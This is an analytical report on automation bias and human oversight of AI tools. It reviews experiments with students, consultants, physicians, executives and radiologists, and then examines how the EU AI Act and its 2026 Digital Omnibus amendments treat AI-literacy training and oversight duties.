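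What people are held accountable for probably matters too. The image-sorting workers whose reliance on AI was visible to a human resources specialist got fewer answers right. They had a reason to avoid appearing dependent on the AI, but no extra reason to be correct. A retail chain that wants better oversight of its scheduling program should therefore hold shop managers responsible for whether the shifts worked, not for how often they overruled the program.

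Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias. They found complacency mainly where several tasks compete for a person's attention, as they did in the Berlin simulation and do in most managers' working days. It affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not overcome it. They were more pessimistic about automation bias, which they wrote "cannot be prevented by training or instructions".

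That is hard to reconcile with the experiments unless "prevented" means eliminated. Instruction reduced errors of commission, and Manzey was one of the researchers who found that people who had seen a failure checked more. Two years after the review, he and his colleagues wrote that direct experience of failures may be an effective countermeasure. The evidence suggests that training can reduce errors, but organisations should still expect some trained people to follow bad advice.

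Training could also put people off a useful tool. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka found that people with an aid were right 89% of the time on events where it made no mistake, compared with 84% for people without one. If training makes staff ignore the aid, they lose that five-point advantage. Bahner and colleagues recorded how much students checked and which errors they made, but not how often they rejected a correct diagnosis, so their results don't show whether the training had this effect.

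### How people react to AI errors in 2026

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) measured how willing people were to use a generative AI tool after seeing it fail. In an experiment, they showed 577 American adults ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. Depending on their group, participants saw one, three or five failures. They guessed the outcome of each attempt before seeing it, for a small reward, and afterwards read a summary of how often the tool had failed.

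They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves. If their prompt produced the right diagram, they would earn $0.50. The computer drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under these rules, the best strategy is to bid what the chance is worth. For a tool that succeeds 90% of the time, that is 0.9 × $0.50, or $0.45.

| Failures seen in ten attempts | Worth of one use at that success rate | Average bid |
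|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 |

People who saw more failures bid less, as expected. But between the first row and the last, the value of using the tool fell by 20 cents while bids fell by only six, less than a third of the adjustment the failures warranted. Part of this gap could have reasons other than misjudging the tool. Participants may have doubted their ability to write a good prompt, which would lower bids most among those who had seen a reliable tool, and many people dislike gambling even small sums.

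Anthis and colleagues also expected failures on simple diagrams to discourage people more than failures on complicated ones, because a tool that gets easy things wrong seems less predictable. The average bids were $0.23 after simple failures and $0.25 after complicated ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

The bids measure willingness to use a tool, which is quite different from what the Berlin log measures. Participants decided whether to pay before the tool had produced anything, so they had no output to check. A person could become less willing to use a tool and still accept its next wrong answer. *Learning to Trust* comes closer to a test of oversight because its participants had to judge the AI's answers, but it did not track them over months of ordinary work.

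Such follow-up is rare. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials in which people made decisions with an algorithm's help. Only 51 of them, or 19%, dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes with repeated use. People may come to accept all of the algorithm's advice, start ignoring its alerts, or gradually learn when its advice is good. Wang and Baiocchi cite earlier studies in which an algorithm's early mistakes made people sceptical, and they later relied on it too little.

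They propose separating the effect of a tool into parts. The immediate effect is the change in results when someone uses the tool for the first time. The habituation effect is the further change between a first-time user and someone who has had it all along. Together they make up the total:

total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

Suppose shop managers produce 80 good rotas out of 100 without a scheduling program, 90 in their first week with it and 84 after six months. The immediate effect is +10, the habituation effect is −6 and the total is +4. A one-week trial would have made the program look more than twice as useful as it was after six months. If the managers then produced only 75 good rotas without the program, they would also have lost some skill, which Wang and Baiocchi measure separately.

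They recommend estimating all of this by randomly assigning people to have the tool throughout, never have it, start using it at different times or stop using it at different times. A company could add failure training to the same design by giving it to half the people in each group. The company would then see whether the training slows the decline, which matters more than whether people are careful on the day they are trained.

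### When the first experience is a faultless demonstration

None of these experiments involved a manager watching a sales demonstration, so applying their results to one is an inference. A manager who sees a tool work perfectly, and whose contract mentions that it can make mistakes, is much like the Berlin students who only heard a warning. If the results carry over, that manager will check the tool less than a colleague who has seen it fail and be more likely to miss its first serious error.

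The experiment by Anthis and colleagues suggests that seeing a machine's mistakes also affects how much people will pay for it. Bids rose as the number of visible failures fell from five to one, so a demonstration with none would probably raise them a little further. But every participant saw at least one failure, and a manager spending a company's money may be more suspicious than someone bidding 27 cents.

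There is some evidence that faultless performance does not itself make people careless. If it did, students who saw 20 correct diagnoses should have followed the final wrong one more often than those who saw five, but they followed it slightly less often (5 of 44 against 6 of 44). The danger of a demonstration without errors may therefore be that it doesn't show how the tool fails. If so, a buyer could easily correct this by asking to see the tool fail.

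The seller should not be the only one choosing which failures trainees see. A vendor of scanning equipment might show a false alarm caused by an umbrella, a harmless error that even makes the scanner look sensitive. That would teach guards nothing about the knives it misses. The buyer's tests are a better source because they include both false alarms and misses, and the cases resemble the ones staff will face.

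Staff using a good tool would take too long to come across its failures by themselves. As in the scanner trials, a manager would need to see about 300 recommendations to be fairly sure of seeing an error that occurs once in 100, and might not recognise it. The aid in the second Berlin experiment failed on two of ten faults in training and three of 14 in the test, so the students learned about a machine that was wrong roughly a fifth of the time. The lesson may not be as strong for a tool that rarely fails.

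For the retail chain, a training session could use old rotas whose results head office already knows. Shop managers would decide whether to approve each one before learning how the day went. The set should include both bad recommendations and problems the program did not flag, such as a shift with nobody qualified to open the pharmacy counter. Most of the rotas should be sound, and managers should lose points for rejecting those.

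The chain should immediately tell the managers what they missed, as the Berlin experimenters did, and ask whether they opened the sales figures and what they saw in them. It could repeat the exercise three months later with different rotas, without saying which contain errors. Using old rotas keeps the planted mistakes out of real shifts.

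## Trials that gave trained professionals wrong AI advice

The Berlin students learned to check a machine by watching it fail. Many workplace courses instead explain what AI can do, teach people to write prompts and warn them that it makes mistakes. A few trials have tested people with this kind of training on tasks where the AI was wrong. In the largest, which assigned the training at random, trained people did no better than untrained people.

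### The consultants' trial

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Of these, 385 worked on product ideas, which GPT-4 handled well. The other 373 worked on a business problem that the researchers and BCG had designed so that GPT-4 would mislead them.

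The problem concerned Kleding, a fictional clothing company with separate brands for men, women and children. The consultants had to tell its chief executive which brand to invest in to increase revenue. They received a spreadsheet of each brand's results and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. Given the same material, GPT-4 recommended the wrong brand on its first attempt. A consultant could get the right answer by reading the interviews carefully or by prompting GPT-4 to reason further.

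The researchers randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a training session. *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), BCG's own account of the experiment, describes the session as a crash course of about 30 minutes. Consultants learned good ways to use GPT-4, saw them applied to a sample task, and then tried GPT-4 on a problem they had just solved without it. Those in the Kleding group also heard about the pitfalls of using GPT-4 for problem-solving, saw an example of it reasoning badly, and were warned not to rely on it heavily for such tasks.

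| Group | Consultants | Correct | Average time | Quality of argument, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 129 | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 119 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and training | 125 | 60.0% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

Together, the two groups with GPT-4 were right 65% of the time, 19 percentage points below the 84.5% scored by the group without AI. BCG reports the same result as a 23% fall relative to that group's score.

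Both GPT-4 groups did significantly worse than the consultants without AI. The trained group did 10.6 points worse than the untrained group, but this gap is less certain, with p-values of 0.08 to 0.10 depending on what the researchers controlled for. Its 95% interval runs from the trained group being about 22 points worse to about one point better. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the training did harm, but fairly good evidence that it did not help much. Researchers would need about 310 consultants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap this size.

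This problem is a better test of oversight than any confidence survey because whether the final answer was right directly measures errors caught. But GPT-4's first answer was always wrong, so a consultant who ignored it completely would have done no worse, and the problem did not test whether training helps people tell good advice from bad.

### Why the training did not help

The consultants could solve the problem, since more than five in six did so without AI. They also had good reason to try, because taking part counted towards their bonuses and BCG told managers who the top performers were. The trained group doesn't seem to have started out weaker. All the consultants had first solved a similar problem without AI, and adjusting for those results hardly changed the gap.

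Candelon and colleagues suggest that training may have made the consultants overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4. They present this only as a possibility, but McGlauflin (2023), writing in Fortune, gave it as the reason. In General Assembly's survey, leaders who had attended AI training were more confident than those who had not, which makes the explanation plausible. However, neither BCG nor the researchers report how confident the consultants felt after the session. The trained group finished almost five minutes sooner than the untrained group, which could reflect either overconfidence or greater speed at getting a finished answer out of GPT-4.

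If the gap is real, a more likely explanation is that the session warned consultants about GPT-4 while also teaching them to get more out of it. The teaching seems to have worked. Among the consultants who developed product ideas, those with training scored 5.86 out of 10 for the quality of their work, significantly higher than the 5.68 for those with GPT-4 alone. On the Kleding problem, the trained group wrote the most persuasive notes. They may have used more of GPT-4's output, including its wrong recommendation. The company's platform recorded every prompt and reply, so researchers could test this by comparing how much of GPT-4's text each group kept.

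The warning that GPT-4 can reason badly was also too general to show consultants where it went wrong in this case. A more useful warning would have been that GPT-4 may rely on a spreadsheet and overlook an interview remark that contradicts it. The Berlin students likewise improved mainly at catching the kind of failure they had seen.

In the practice exercise, the consultants tried GPT-4 on a problem they had already solved, but BCG's description doesn't mention anyone telling them whether GPT-4's answer was right. A consultant who got a fluent wrong answer and no correction could easily have come away trusting GPT-4 more.

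Many consultants told BCG that they had found GPT-4's reasons very convincing. Graders who didn't know the right answer also scored the consultants' notes for clarity and persuasiveness. They gave higher scores to consultants who used GPT-4 and got the answer wrong (about 7 out of 10 on average, by the researchers' adjusted estimates) than to consultants who got it right without AI (6.0). This is a serious problem for companies that rely on a senior person to review AI-assisted work, because a manager who read only the notes, and not the interviews, would tend to prefer the wrong recommendation.

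### Physicians who had all taken an AI course

A longer course might protect people better than a half-hour session. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The training covered what chatbots can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

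Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to receive the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, they inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the participants read the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted gap |
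|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The reasoning score covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. Both gaps were highly significant, with 95% intervals of about 8 to 20 points and 10 to 27 points.

These averages include the three cases with sound advice, so they understate how much the flawed advice lowered accuracy. If physicians in the second group did as well as the other group on the cases with sound advice, they ranked the correct diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice, compared with 90.5% for physicians who got sound advice. The drop was probably larger among physicians who read the flawed advice, because the 62% also includes any who never looked at it.

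The trial shows that trained physicians still make mistakes when the AI is wrong. It doesn't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. To find out, the researchers would also have needed untrained physicians, some given sound advice and some given flawed advice. Flawed advice lowered the trained physicians' scores by 14 points. If it had lowered untrained physicians' scores by 25 points, the course would have prevented 11 points of the damage. A 14-point drop would mean the course prevented none, and an 8-point drop would mean it made physicians easier to mislead.

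An earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, has the same limitation. In it, 58 trained physicians in Pakistan worked through written cases. Those who could use a chatbot scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with conventional resources only. The researchers conclude that this underscores a "critical need for AI education". But both groups had taken the course, so the 29-point difference measures the benefit of the chatbot and doesn't show whether the course helped.

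The chatbot working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. Some of them must have rejected or overlooked good advice, or left out details that the chatbot included and the graders rewarded. A course that only made physicians more suspicious could therefore reduce the benefit they get from the chatbot. The group with flawed advice in the later trial scored 73.3%, well above the 42.6% scored by physicians without a chatbot in the earlier one. The comparison is rough because the two trials tested different people at different times, but it suggests that advice with serious errors can still be better than no advice.

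### Executives who asked ChatGPT about a share price

Most of the consultants were early in their careers, and the physicians were diagnosing patients. An experiment published by Harvard Business Review in 2025 tested more than 300 managers and executives. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes how they looked at a recent chart of Nvidia's share price and privately forecast the price a month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the forecast in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Afterwards, everyone made a second forecast.

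Executives who consulted ChatGPT raised their forecasts by an average of $5.11, while those who talked to each other lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT group's revised forecasts turned out to be less accurate than its original ones, and the other group's turned out to be more accurate.

The change in forecasts is good evidence that a chatbot and a group of colleagues can push executives in different directions. The evidence on accuracy is much weaker because all the forecasts concerned one company's shares in one month. If Nvidia's price had jumped, the ChatGPT group's optimism would have looked like good judgement. Repeating the experiment with 50 different shares over several months would help fix this, but adding 300 more people would not.

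The researchers also concluded that ChatGPT had made executives overconfident, because more of them gave forecasts with decimals. Using decimals is a doubtful measure of confidence, since executives may have copied the figure from ChatGPT, while people in a discussion may tend to settle on a round number.

This experiment measured reliance and the accuracy of the result. It did not measure whether executives could catch an error, since nobody planted one and nobody knew at the time which answers were right. It also did not test training, because the researchers trained neither group. Çelebi lists "train teams and establish guidelines" among the lessons for companies, but the experiment gives more support to another suggestion, having colleagues debate the AI's output. The experiment did not test that either, as no group used ChatGPT and then discussed its answer.

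### Short lessons and one-line warnings

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a game to teach people about AI in a single sitting. The player takes the part of a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and goes through the stages of its training by predicting the next word, imitating example answers and choosing the reply that people would prefer. Players also learn why chatbots invent facts and how they can flatter or manipulate.

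The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to play the game or watch a video about the history of AI. A chatbot then tried to persuade each person to donate to charity, hand over money for no good reason, or choose a particular hotel. The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower among those who had played the game. If the chatbot persuaded half of the video group, for example, it would have persuaded about 37% of the game group. The 95% interval is wide, from a 1% to a 66% reduction in the odds.

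Players rated their AI literacy higher than video viewers did, at 55 out of 70 against 51, but self-ratings are a poor guide to what people know. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, so the game did not work simply by reducing trust more than the video did.

Being persuaded is a form of reliance, and it isn't always a mistake. Someone who refuses to give to a real charity has not caught an error, and the hotel that the chatbot promoted may have been a good one. Players may have become more discerning. Among the people who paid, players gave more than the others to the charity ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot that asked for money without a cause ($43 against $61). But these averages leave out everyone who refused to pay, so the groups may no longer be comparable. Playing the game might help a manager resist a sales chatbot without making them better at spotting a bad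 rota.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which every participant received an even shorter warning, that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". As in the physicians' trial, there was no unwarned group for comparison, so the studies don't show what the warning achieved. They do show that it fell well short of preventing errors. In the second study, participants researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Telling managers to "check the output" may therefore leave them more certain of a wrong answer.

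The first study, with 192 people recruited online, also tested a way to slow them down. Half read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers before discussing the question with it. This made them more accurate when GPT-4's own answer was wrong, but not overall. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so a three-point fall in accuracy on those would cancel a nine-point gain on the rest.

### Help at the moment of decision

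Warnings may work better when they are about the specific case a person is assessing. The 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* involved 72 physicians with AI training, who each assessed six cases. They could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, along with a score and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. The light showed the average rating from three AI models from different families.

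The physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score covered sound cases as well as flawed ones, so the gain did not come just from physicians rejecting everything. This is some of the best evidence that organisations can help trained people deal with bad AI advice, but the trial tested a change to the tool's display rather than a training course.

The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so either could have produced the benefit. The light also depends on other models to detect ChatGPT's errors. They may easily detect an error that a researcher has planted in ChatGPT's answer, since they would not have made it themselves, but they could be much worse at detecting errors that they share with ChatGPT. If three models all miss the same rare disease, the physician will see a green light beside the wrong diagnosis.

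For a shop manager, a similar cue might be a warning beside Saturday's shift that the program's last four Saturday forecasts were too low. The warning would be based on the chain's own sales records instead of another AI's opinion, and it would show the manager which shift needs checking.

### Which kinds of training have evidence behind them

Much of the disagreement about AI training comes from treating the five studies below as if they tested the same thing. Only two of them compared people who received a lesson with people who did not, and only one of those two measured errors.

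| Study | Preparation | Group without it? | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | 30 minutes on prompts and pitfalls | Yes | Errors in final answers |
| Qazi and colleagues | 20-hour AI course | No | Errors in diagnoses |
| Executives' forecasts, in Çelebi | None | n/a | Reliance and forecast accuracy |
| Fan and colleagues | Game about how chatbots learn | Yes | Self-rated knowledge and persuasion |
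| Recchia and colleagues | One-sentence warning | No | Accuracy and confidence |

There is evidence that a short course on prompts helps people get better work out of an AI on tasks it does well. But the evidence is against using such a course to help them catch errors, at least in the form BCG used. General AI literacy lessons can raise people's opinion of their own knowledge and may make them harder to persuade, but the trials here don't show that the lessons help people catch errors. It is still unclear whether the 20-hour course does.

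The best-supported training shows people a tool's failures and tells them what they missed, although the evidence comes from small experiments with students. The consultants' session included one example of failure, which suggests that an example alone isn't enough. The Berlin students, by contrast, encountered failures while doing the task, and in the second experiment they learned afterwards which ones they had missed.

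### Do results from older models still apply?

The consultants used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, and far better models have since replaced it. A current model might well solve the Kleding problem on the first attempt, so the 60% and 70.6% don't predict how often consultants would go wrong today. Dell'Acqua and colleagues similarly write that a new model can bring a task within AI's abilities.

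The human side of the problem seems to have changed less. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people recruited online the two most likely answers from GPT-5-mini, a more recent model, with a short explanation of each. They used questions on which the model's confidence was lowest. This help raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose 17.4 points where the model was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, but the smaller gain could be due to chance. The help therefore made people better at accepting correct answers, but it did not clearly improve their ability to reject wrong ones.

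Better models also change what training has to achieve. Suppose a course raises the share of errors that managers catch from 40% to 60%, but also makes them reject 7% of sound recommendations instead of 5%. If the tool is wrong in 250 of 1,000 cases, they catch 50 more errors and reject 15 more sound recommendations, so the course is worthwhile. If it is wrong in 20 of 1,000, they catch four more errors and reject about 20 more sound recommendations. The course then does more harm than good unless a missed error is at least five times as harmful as a needless rejection. That could easily be true in a hospital, but it probably isn't for most shop rotas.

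### Do results from consultants and doctors apply to managers?

Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied early-career consultants and caution that results may differ for more experienced managers. Studies of radiologists suggest that experience helps, but only up to a point. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment in which 27 radiologists received suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

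| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced group resisted wrong advice more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still got more than half of the mammograms with wrong advice wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 study of trainee radiologists, found a similar pattern. When a chatbot's estimate of cancer risk was deliberately wrong, the share of correct decisions about what to do next fell from 84% to 67%. Diagnostic accuracy dropped sharply among early-stage trainees but held steady among advanced ones.

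Experience of the task itself seems to protect people, but a manager may not have it. A shop manager who has worked 200 Saturdays can probably tell that two people won't be enough to staff the next one. A head of HR who has never worked in a warehouse has no such knowledge to help her check a program's ranking of warehouse applicants, however many years she has spent in management. The executives who asked ChatGPT about Nvidia were senior, and they still raised their forecasts.

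Working conditions also differ, mostly in ways that make a manager's job harder. The consultants had up to an hour for one recommendation, and BCG rewarded them for quality, not speed. A regional manager may have 30 rotas to approve in a morning. But the consultants saw the Kleding problem only once, while the manager finds out every week how the last set of rotas turned out. She can learn from these results if the company records which rotas went wrong and shows her.

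The form of the advice may also matter. GPT-4 gave consultants a confident argument for the wrong brand, and many found it convincing. Scheduling software usually shows only a rota, and a ranking tool only a score. Managers may find a bare score easier to doubt than a well-written explanation, but the score also gives them less to check. Vendors are now adding chatbots that explain such scores, though an explanation won't necessarily help managers notice when a score is wrong.

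## The European Union's rules on AI training and competent oversight

European law relies heavily on trained people to catch an AI's errors, although trials give little reason to expect that a short course will enable them to do so. The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates "providers", which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and "deployers", which use them at work. A retail chain that buys scheduling software is a deployer. The most important rules for its managers are Article 4 on the AI literacy of staff, Article 14 on designing high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and Article 26 on who does the overseeing. As of December 2026, only Article 4 applies. In July, a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI weakened Article 4 and postponed the other two.

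### What the Act requires

Article 4 covers every organisation that uses AI at work, however harmless the tool. The organisation must take measures on the AI literacy of its staff and of anyone else who operates AI on its behalf. It has to consider what these people already know, where they will use the tool and whom it will affect. The Act does not set a syllabus, a number of hours or a test.

Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that an overseer can understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and overrule or stop it. The design must also help the overseer stay aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of this requirement. Awareness may not be enough, since training about automation bias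 reduced only one kind of error in the experiments by Skitka and colleagues.

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them. An employer covered by Article 26 therefore has to decide who may overrule a tool, which a voluntary company policy can leave open.

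Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions that give the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and how they measured it, any known circumstances that could make it less accurate or cause harm, and the oversight it needs. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover the system's performance for particular groups of people and the data used to train and test it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the full text with the recent changes marked.

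This is more than many buyers get now, but the Act doesn't specify which accuracy measures to report, so a seller might give an AUC without the false positive rate. Article 26 also doesn't require deployers to validate the tool locally before using it.

### Which workplace tools count as high-risk

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated guide, explains that a system can be high-risk in two ways. It can have a role in a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, or it can have a sensitive use listed in Annex III of the Act. The annex's employment entry covers recruiting and selecting people; making decisions about promotion, dismissal or the terms of work; monitoring and evaluating staff; and allocating tasks according to behaviour or personal traits.

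| Tool | High-risk? | Articles 13, 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Software that ranks job applicants | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Software that rates staff or recommends dismissals | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Shift-scheduling software | Depends on what it uses to assign work | 2 December 2027, if high-risk |
| Software that predicts sepsis or reads scans | Yes, if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
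| Weapons scanner at a school entrance | Probably not | n/a |

A scheduling program that only matches available staff to expected customer numbers is probably not on the list. A program that gives the busiest shifts to the people with the best sales records probably is, because it allocates work based on individual behaviour. The Act also exempts some listed systems that do only a narrow or preparatory task, unless they profile people. The provider decides whether the exemption applies and must document that decision. The Commission has issued draft guidelines on classification, according to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

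General-purpose chatbots fit awkwardly into this scheme. ChatGPT does not become a high-risk product just because a manager could ask it whom to dismiss. But a company that adapts a chatbot to a high-risk purpose can become a provider, with far heavier duties than a deployer has. An employer cannot meet either set of duties if it doesn't know its managers are consulting a chatbot about layoffs.

### The position in December 2026

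The original Article 4, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024), required organisations to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the Omnibus amendments, they must instead take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual.

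The old wording required an organisation only to do its best, but it set a goal for what staff should know. An inspector could have asked whether a shop manager knew enough to supervise the scheduling program. Under the new wording, the inspector can ask what the chain did to help her learn, and the chain can answer well even if she learned little. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply, and these may matter more than the article.

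The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | 2 February 2025 | Already applies, with the new wording |
| High-risk rules for listed uses, including employment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

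The EU blamed the delay partly on missing technical standards, which would tell companies in detail how to comply. According to the European Parliament, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management for AI providers, and were still working on the rest. The Commission had wanted the new dates to depend on when support such as these standards was ready, but the final text sets fixed dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains.

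Many tools will remain exempt from the high-risk rules for longer. If a provider first puts a hiring tool on the European market before 2 December 2027, the rules will not apply to it until its design changes significantly, even for an employer that buys the unchanged tool in 2029. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. Because software changes constantly, much of the rules' effect will depend on which updates count as significant.

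National market surveillance authorities supervise most employers. The European Commission's AI Office has sole authority over most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over AI in very large online platforms and search engines. That authority extends to a deployer only if the deployer and the provider belong to the same corporate group. For example, if managers at a French retailer use ChatGPT, the AI Office supervises OpenAI and a French authority supervises the retailer.

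The penalties for breaching Article 26 and Article 4 also differ. Once Article 26 applies, a deployer that breaches it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. Article 4 is not among the provisions that carry this fine, so the penalty for a retailer that ignores it depends on national law. However, the AI Office can impose the larger fines on companies it supervises for breaching any applicable provision, including Article 4. AI developers could therefore face the strictest enforcement of the literacy duty, although their staff probably need the training least.

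### The dispute over the literacy duty

The Commission's original proposal of November 2025, marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act* (2026), went further. The Commission and national governments would have encouraged AI literacy, and employers would have had no duty of their own.

The amending regulation justifies loosening the rules on the grounds that strict duties do not suit every kind of organisation and create extra work, particularly for smaller businesses. It adds that AI literacy should be a strategic priority whether or not the law requires it. The concern about small firms is reasonable, since Article 4 covers a bakery that answers emails with a chatbot as well as a hospital. But even the old wording took account of how an organisation used AI, so the bakery never needed a hospital's training programme. The argument about strategic priorities is weaker, because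 the duty is meant to reach companies that do not already treat AI literacy as a priority, and it takes little away from those that do.

AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) welcomes the decision to keep the duty. AI Campus is a learning platform, so it has an interest in demand for training, but there is a good argument for its view. Article 4 is the only one of the three articles in force until December 2027. After that, it will still be the only one that covers tools outside the high-risk category, such as a simple scheduling program or a weapons scanner.

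Others thought the Omnibus changed too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) complains of overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", and argues that they mainly gave the EU more time.

The two sides disagreed about how firmly the law should require training, but neither version of Article 4 requires anyone to check that the training works. BCG's half-hour session would probably have counted as a measure under both versions, although the consultants who took it were no better at rejecting GPT-4's wrong answer than those who didn't.

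### Ben Green's criticism

The high-risk rules rest on the stronger assumption that a competent person with enough training and authority will notice when the system is wrong. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) observes that people increasingly see human involvement as a necessary safeguard against biased or mistaken automated decisions. Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that little evidence supports this confidence.

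Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including the EU's first draft of the AI Act. Twenty of them restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, a restriction an agency can get around by having someone approve each decision without reading it. Fourteen stressed human discretion. Seven called for "meaningful" oversight, usually by someone who can overrule the system, understands how it works and considers other information too.

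Green first objects that people do these things badly. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overruled risk scores that recommended releasing defendants, and tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same score. Explanations of an algorithm's output sometimes made people trust it more even when it was wrong. The job itself is also difficult, since organisations usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

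The second objection is that oversight rules make bad tools easier to adopt and move the blame to the people using them. After Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators. The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) raise a similar concern about a forklift whose AI fails to brake for a pedestrian. They want responsibility to stay with the companies that design, make and deploy such machines, not the driver.

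Green also finds a contradiction in a Wisconsin court case. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing, but upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that it would have been the same without the score. If a score may never change a decision, there is no reason to use it. An employer has the same problem if it tells recruiters to use a ranking tool but never to let it influence their decisions.

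The evidence supports the conclusion that oversight is unreliable and that nobody should assume it works, which is weaker than Green's conclusion. Green mentions one exception, a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The Berlin students who had seen missed alarms in training were much better at catching the next one. An overseer can also know something the tool doesn't, as when a shop manager knows about a street festival on Saturday. And even if a tool is more accurate on average, a person may still be able to spot its worst mistakes.

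But Green is right that oversight should not excuse a poor tool. If staff have to reverse a large share of its recommendations, the organisation should improve the tool or stop using it. Green proposes that before a government agency uses an algorithm, it should justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval. A private employer has no electorate to consult, and Article 26 requires it only to inform workers' representatives, but it could also present the same evidence to them.

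### Professionals who knew the AI could discriminate

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment, which involved 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy.

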